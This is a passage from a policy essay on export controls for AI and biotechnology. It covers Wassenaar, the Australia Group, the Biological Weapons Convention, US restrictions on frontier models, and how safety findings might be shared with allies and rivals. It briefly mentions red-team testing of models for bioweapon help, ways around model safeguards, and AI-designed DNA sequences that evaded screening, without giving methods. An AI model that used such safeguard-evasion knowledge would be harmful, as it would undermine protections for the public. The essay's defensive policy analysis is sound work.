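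The case suggests that CoCom's list had kept something valuable from the Soviet Union, which paid for a secret deal because it could not easily buy or build such machines. The machines needed maintenance and could make only so many propellers, so the leak did less damage than smuggled model weights might.

### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

CoCom closed in 1994, but its members kept their restrictions while they negotiated a successor, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. They also wanted to give Russia better access to high-technology markets. The successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. It now has 42 members, including Russia, India and the United States, but not China. Members agree by consensus on the lists of controlled items, then each decides on its own exports. Unlike in CoCom, no member can block another's sale.

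To bring an AI model that breaks into networks under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a government would first have to describe it in technical terms. Wassenaar's members agreed in 2013 to restrict certain tools for making and controlling intrusion software. Some models might fit that wording, but it was not written with models in mind. A new entry would need the consent of all 42 members, and each would then have to put it into national law. As a member, Russia could block the entry, even if the aim was to keep the model from Russia.

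The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists changes to the entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. It mentions no AI models. The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026.

Governments have begun to bypass the veto. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, reports that the European Union and a growing number of states have adopted several additions outside the arrangement because Russia blocked them. By late 2024 the United States and its allies were considering a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). In 2025 the EU created a separate series of entries after its member states agreed among themselves to restrict items such as quantum computers and very powerful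 chips. It extended the series on 20 November 2026. The new entries mainly cover data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026).

Agreeing on controls within a smaller coalition is faster than waiting for Russia, but exporters then have several lists to follow, and countries outside the coalition have less reason to respect its rules. For AI, Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement may matter less than China's absence from it. Even a unanimous Wassenaar entry on AI models would not bind the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot, whose models are the most likely substitutes for American ones.

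### The Australia Group

The Australia Group covers chemical and biological items. Australia convened it in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran (Wong, 2025, *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group*). It has grown from 15 members to 42 countries and the EU. India joined in 2018, but China and Russia are not members. Like Wassenaar, it publishes common control lists and leaves licensing to each government. Its guidelines also ask a member to consult before selling something that another member has refused to sell to the same buyer. This rule is meant to keep a buyer refused by one member from getting the item from another.

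In 2021 the group agreed to restrict software for genetic synthesisers that can design and build working genetic elements, and BIS then added this software to the American list as 2D352. An AI tool that sends designs to such a machine could fall under this entry, but one that only predicts how a virus will mutate, or suggests a protein for someone else to make, might not.

The group has been slower to deal with AI models themselves. Its experts discussed AI at a June 2026 plenary in Paris and "noted both its benefits and risks", according to the chair's statement (Australia Group, 2026). The statement reports updates to the lists but names no new restriction on AI. It also says members discussed "intangible" transfers, such as those by email, download or conversation, which is how a design tool would normally be transferred.

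### Two promises in one convention

The Biological Weapons Convention includes almost every country, including China, Russia and the United States. Article III forbids members to transfer biological weapons or help anyone make them. In Article X, members promise "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. An AI tool that designs antibodies could come under both articles. The convention has no inspectors and no body that decides which article should prevail, so the exporting government decides. The importing government may then suspect commercial or political motives.

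A working group has been trying to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) since 2022. Its tasks, set out in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), include recommending one mechanism for the cooperation that Article X promises and another for reviewing science and technology. At a session in August 2026, the group's Brazilian chair, Frederico Meyer, warned that AI had helped to design viruses not seen in nature and that governments might fall behind, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

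The convention's members have not agreed on any rule for AI models. In *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, biosecurity expert Cassidy Nelson suggested that the science mechanism's first topic should be AI and the life sciences, because models change within weeks and diplomatic cycles take years. SIPRI reports that at the UN in 2025 the United States invited countries to join an initiative to use AI to check compliance with the convention. The initiative would not restrict who could buy AI.

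By the end of the August session, delegates had provisionally settled 93.5 per cent of the report's text, but the group works by consensus and no paragraph is final until everyone accepts the whole. Russia and Iran had objected in earlier sessions. In August, nearly all the other speakers supported wording on who could fund the cooperation mechanism, but the United States opposed it. The United States also wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that China promotes. Governments are unlikely to agree soon on which AI tools to license if they can't agree on how to mention a voluntary code.

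The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini was hopeful but warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding". James Lewis is more sceptical. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), he calls proposals for an international agreement on using AI to make biological weapons "disconnected from reality". The convention's history supports him, since talks on a binding verification protocol collapsed in 2001. But a science panel would be useful even without a binding agreement, because it could give governments that distrust each other a shared account of what the tools can do.

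### The complaint about supplier groups

China and many developing countries object that a few rich suppliers write the control lists and then deny everyone else technology for peaceful use. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly passed a Chinese-sponsored resolution, "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security", which complained of undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. The United States and most of its allies voted against it. The Assembly passed another with the same title a year later. Neither is binding, but they helped China present export licensing as a question of development as well as security.

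The complaint has some merit in medicine. A country that cannot buy a bioreactor or a design tool may have to wait for finished vaccines from the country that refused to sell it. The refused country has no vote in the Australia Group and usually no way to appeal. In the convention's working group, some importing countries want a right to challenge refusals, which the exporters resist as a threat to their sovereignty. India, now a member of both supplier groups, still asked in August for any verification to treat all countries equally. The delegates agreed on one paragraph about transfer restrictions only after basing it on what earlier conferences had said, and part of the section remained unresolved.

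The suppliers answer that licensing makes trade possible. The Australia Group says its members agree that export controls provide the "confidence, trust and assurance" that trade in sensitive goods requires. A government that could not check buyers might refuse every sale, but a conditional licence lets it approve a vaccine factory. Suppliers can also point out that Article III is as much a part of the convention as Article X, and that many countries outside the group have chosen to use its lists.

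This is a good argument for having licences, but it doesn't show that officials use them fairly. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many medical applications each member refuses, on what grounds, and how long decisions take, none of which is in the group's statement. China's position also has a weakness, because its October 2026 draft would prohibit or restrict exports of several biomedical technologies. But the supplier groups could copy the draft's automatic approvals for health emergencies, which would answer part of the complaint without giving importers a veto over licensing.

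### Allies without access

The American restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Lutnick imposed by letter in June 2026 under existing export rules, applied to allies and rivals alike. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Keir Starmer's government spent a weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption, and that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. An American official told the New York Post that exempting even G7 allies would make no sense. But Starmer's spokesperson told Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026). Officials may have raised the subject informally, which would let both governments describe the conversation as they wished.

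The EU had even less time with the technology, as Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks and the restriction ended that offer within days. On 1 July, the day after Lutnick lifted the restriction, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. He added that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, a United Arab Emirates assistant foreign minister, told Axios in *Trump puts allies on notice* that trusted partners should help set the restrictions so that everyone applied similar standards.

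Sharaf's proposal is close to what CoCom did. Allies have a reason to enforce a rule they helped write, but they may look for another supplier if they learn of it only when their access stops. Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*, reported calls in allied countries for their own AI within days of the restriction. Yet in late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and AI hardware, so they apparently still valued American cooperation.

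Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and foreign AI safety institutes does not prepare the United States for a crisis such as an AI-enabled financial crash, and that it weakens the evidence and trust governments would need to respond together. The restriction did not last long enough to test this, and nobody has identified an attack that it made worse. But much of the best public evidence on what these models can do comes from Britain's AISI, so an American licensing officer would lose information if AISI lost access. The government could have exempted such an institute at little risk, because it knows who works there and the institute already tests dangerous models.

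### Sharing safety findings with foreign experts

American export rules can also keep safety information from friendly experts without any special directive. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, Lawfare, December 2025) explains that evaluators test whether a model could help make a biological weapon by trying to get it to plan one. Their prompts, the model's answers and the final report may contain controlled technology, so showing them to a Canadian colleague in San Francisco may be a deemed export.

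Two sets of US export rules can apply when an AI company shares controlled biological technology with foreign evaluators. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the company often needs no licence if the evaluators are nationals of Australia Group countries. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department applies to military items, are stricter. They cover information about biological agents designed or modified for military use, and their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude this information. Permission can take a month or more, but companies often want to finish an evaluation within weeks. The company can delay the model, use only American evaluators and perhaps miss something, or risk breaking the law.

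Even American evaluators may worry about the EAR's ban on supporting weapons programmes. Bloomfield and colleagues think a good-faith test should not count as support, but they want BIS to say so. OpenAI raised a similar complaint in October 2025 and asked the White House for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The article gives no example of a company cancelling an evaluation for this reason, and OpenAI would benefit from lighter rules. The legal risk is still plausible, since confidential test results don't qualify as published information. Bloomfield and colleagues also see a benefit in the existing law, which gives companies a reason to test their public models carefully because they might be liable if a model gives controlled information to foreigners.

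They propose that BIS and the State Department first issue guidance that explains which licences evaluators need, sets deadlines for decisions and confirms that honest testing is not weapons work. The agencies would then create narrow exemptions under both the EAR and the ITAR. An approved organisation could share findings with foreign specialists without a separate licence each time, provided that it screened its staff, kept records for the government and accepted audits. The ITAR exemption would probably make the most difference, because the EAR already let companies share a good deal with allies.

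### What could go to a rival

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limiting the exemptions to people from low-risk countries, which would presumably exclude China. But some safety knowledge protects the sender only if the rival has it too. If a DNA supplier in Boston refuses a suspicious order, the customer can try one in Shenzhen. This is the second-supplier problem again, except that here each government wants the other country's supplier to refuse.

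The United States and China have some common ground. In February 2026, after unofficial talks, the American organisation NTI and the Chinese organisation CACDA published their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026). It calls for cooperation to stop non-state actors from misusing biology, a goal that doesn't require either government to trust the other's laboratories. Goldsmith's *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* proposes that the two countries exchange intelligence on dangerous uses of open models and seek common standards for screening. The chemical weapons inspectorate's advisers on AI met in Shanghai for three days in June 2025, according to the OPCW (2025).

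One Cold War precedent dates from the early 1960s, when American officials spoke openly about permissive action links, locks that stop a nuclear weapon from working without a code. They did so partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Such locks could make an unauthorised launch less likely without making a Soviet bomb more powerful, and the Americans did not have to hand over the design.

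A similar test works for AI. The information should help the rival prevent harm without helping it cause harm that it could not cause before. The table applies this test to six kinds of safety knowledge. Its judgements are rough, and a specialist would need to check each case.

| Safety knowledge | What it might give away | What could go to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning of an accident or attack** | How advanced the sender's models are | The warning, the date and the kind of system, without the method |
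| **Rules for screening DNA orders** | Which sequences a supplier looks for, and so which ones it misses | The standards and customer checks, but not known gaps |
| **Repair for a software flaw** | The flaw, if someone compares the old and new versions | The repair, released to all users at the same time |
| **Test for dangerous abilities** | How to do the dangerous task, if the questions and model answers are detailed | The test's design and overall scores |
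| **Way around a model's safeguards** | A working method of attack | A general description, after developers have fixed the weakness |
| **Dangerous answers from a model** | The capability itself | Nothing |

Publishing is often the simplest way to share information that passes the test, since it generally needs no licence, but terrorists can read it too. If a finding would teach a state laboratory nothing but would help an amateur, it is safer to send it through a private channel to the rival's government. BIS could license that channel once, for named institutes and listed kinds of information, so officials would not have to apply again during an emergency. Someone would still have to check each message for technical detail, including messages in any exchange of testing methods that Washington and Beijing arrange.

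Joint research needs more care than issuing a warning does. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk biology prohibits purely computational work only if it involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern. An American laboratory might therefore be free to study how a design tool evades screening, but not with a Chinese partner. That caution makes sense if the partners would share the tool, but less so if they would only compare how often their screening systems catch the same harmless test orders.

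Some safety knowledge also makes a system more useful. A method that stops a model from ignoring its instructions could prevent an accident in a hospital, but it could also make a military drone more dependable. This problem is worse for control systems than for medical ones, because a control system that reliably does what its operator wants is both safer and more powerful. DNA screening is a better place to start sharing safety knowledge. In a recent paper in Science, researchers in the United States, Britain and Switzerland showed that AI-designed sequences could get past screening software, and they helped to fix the problem. Chinese DNA suppliers could receive the fix without the sequences that had got through.
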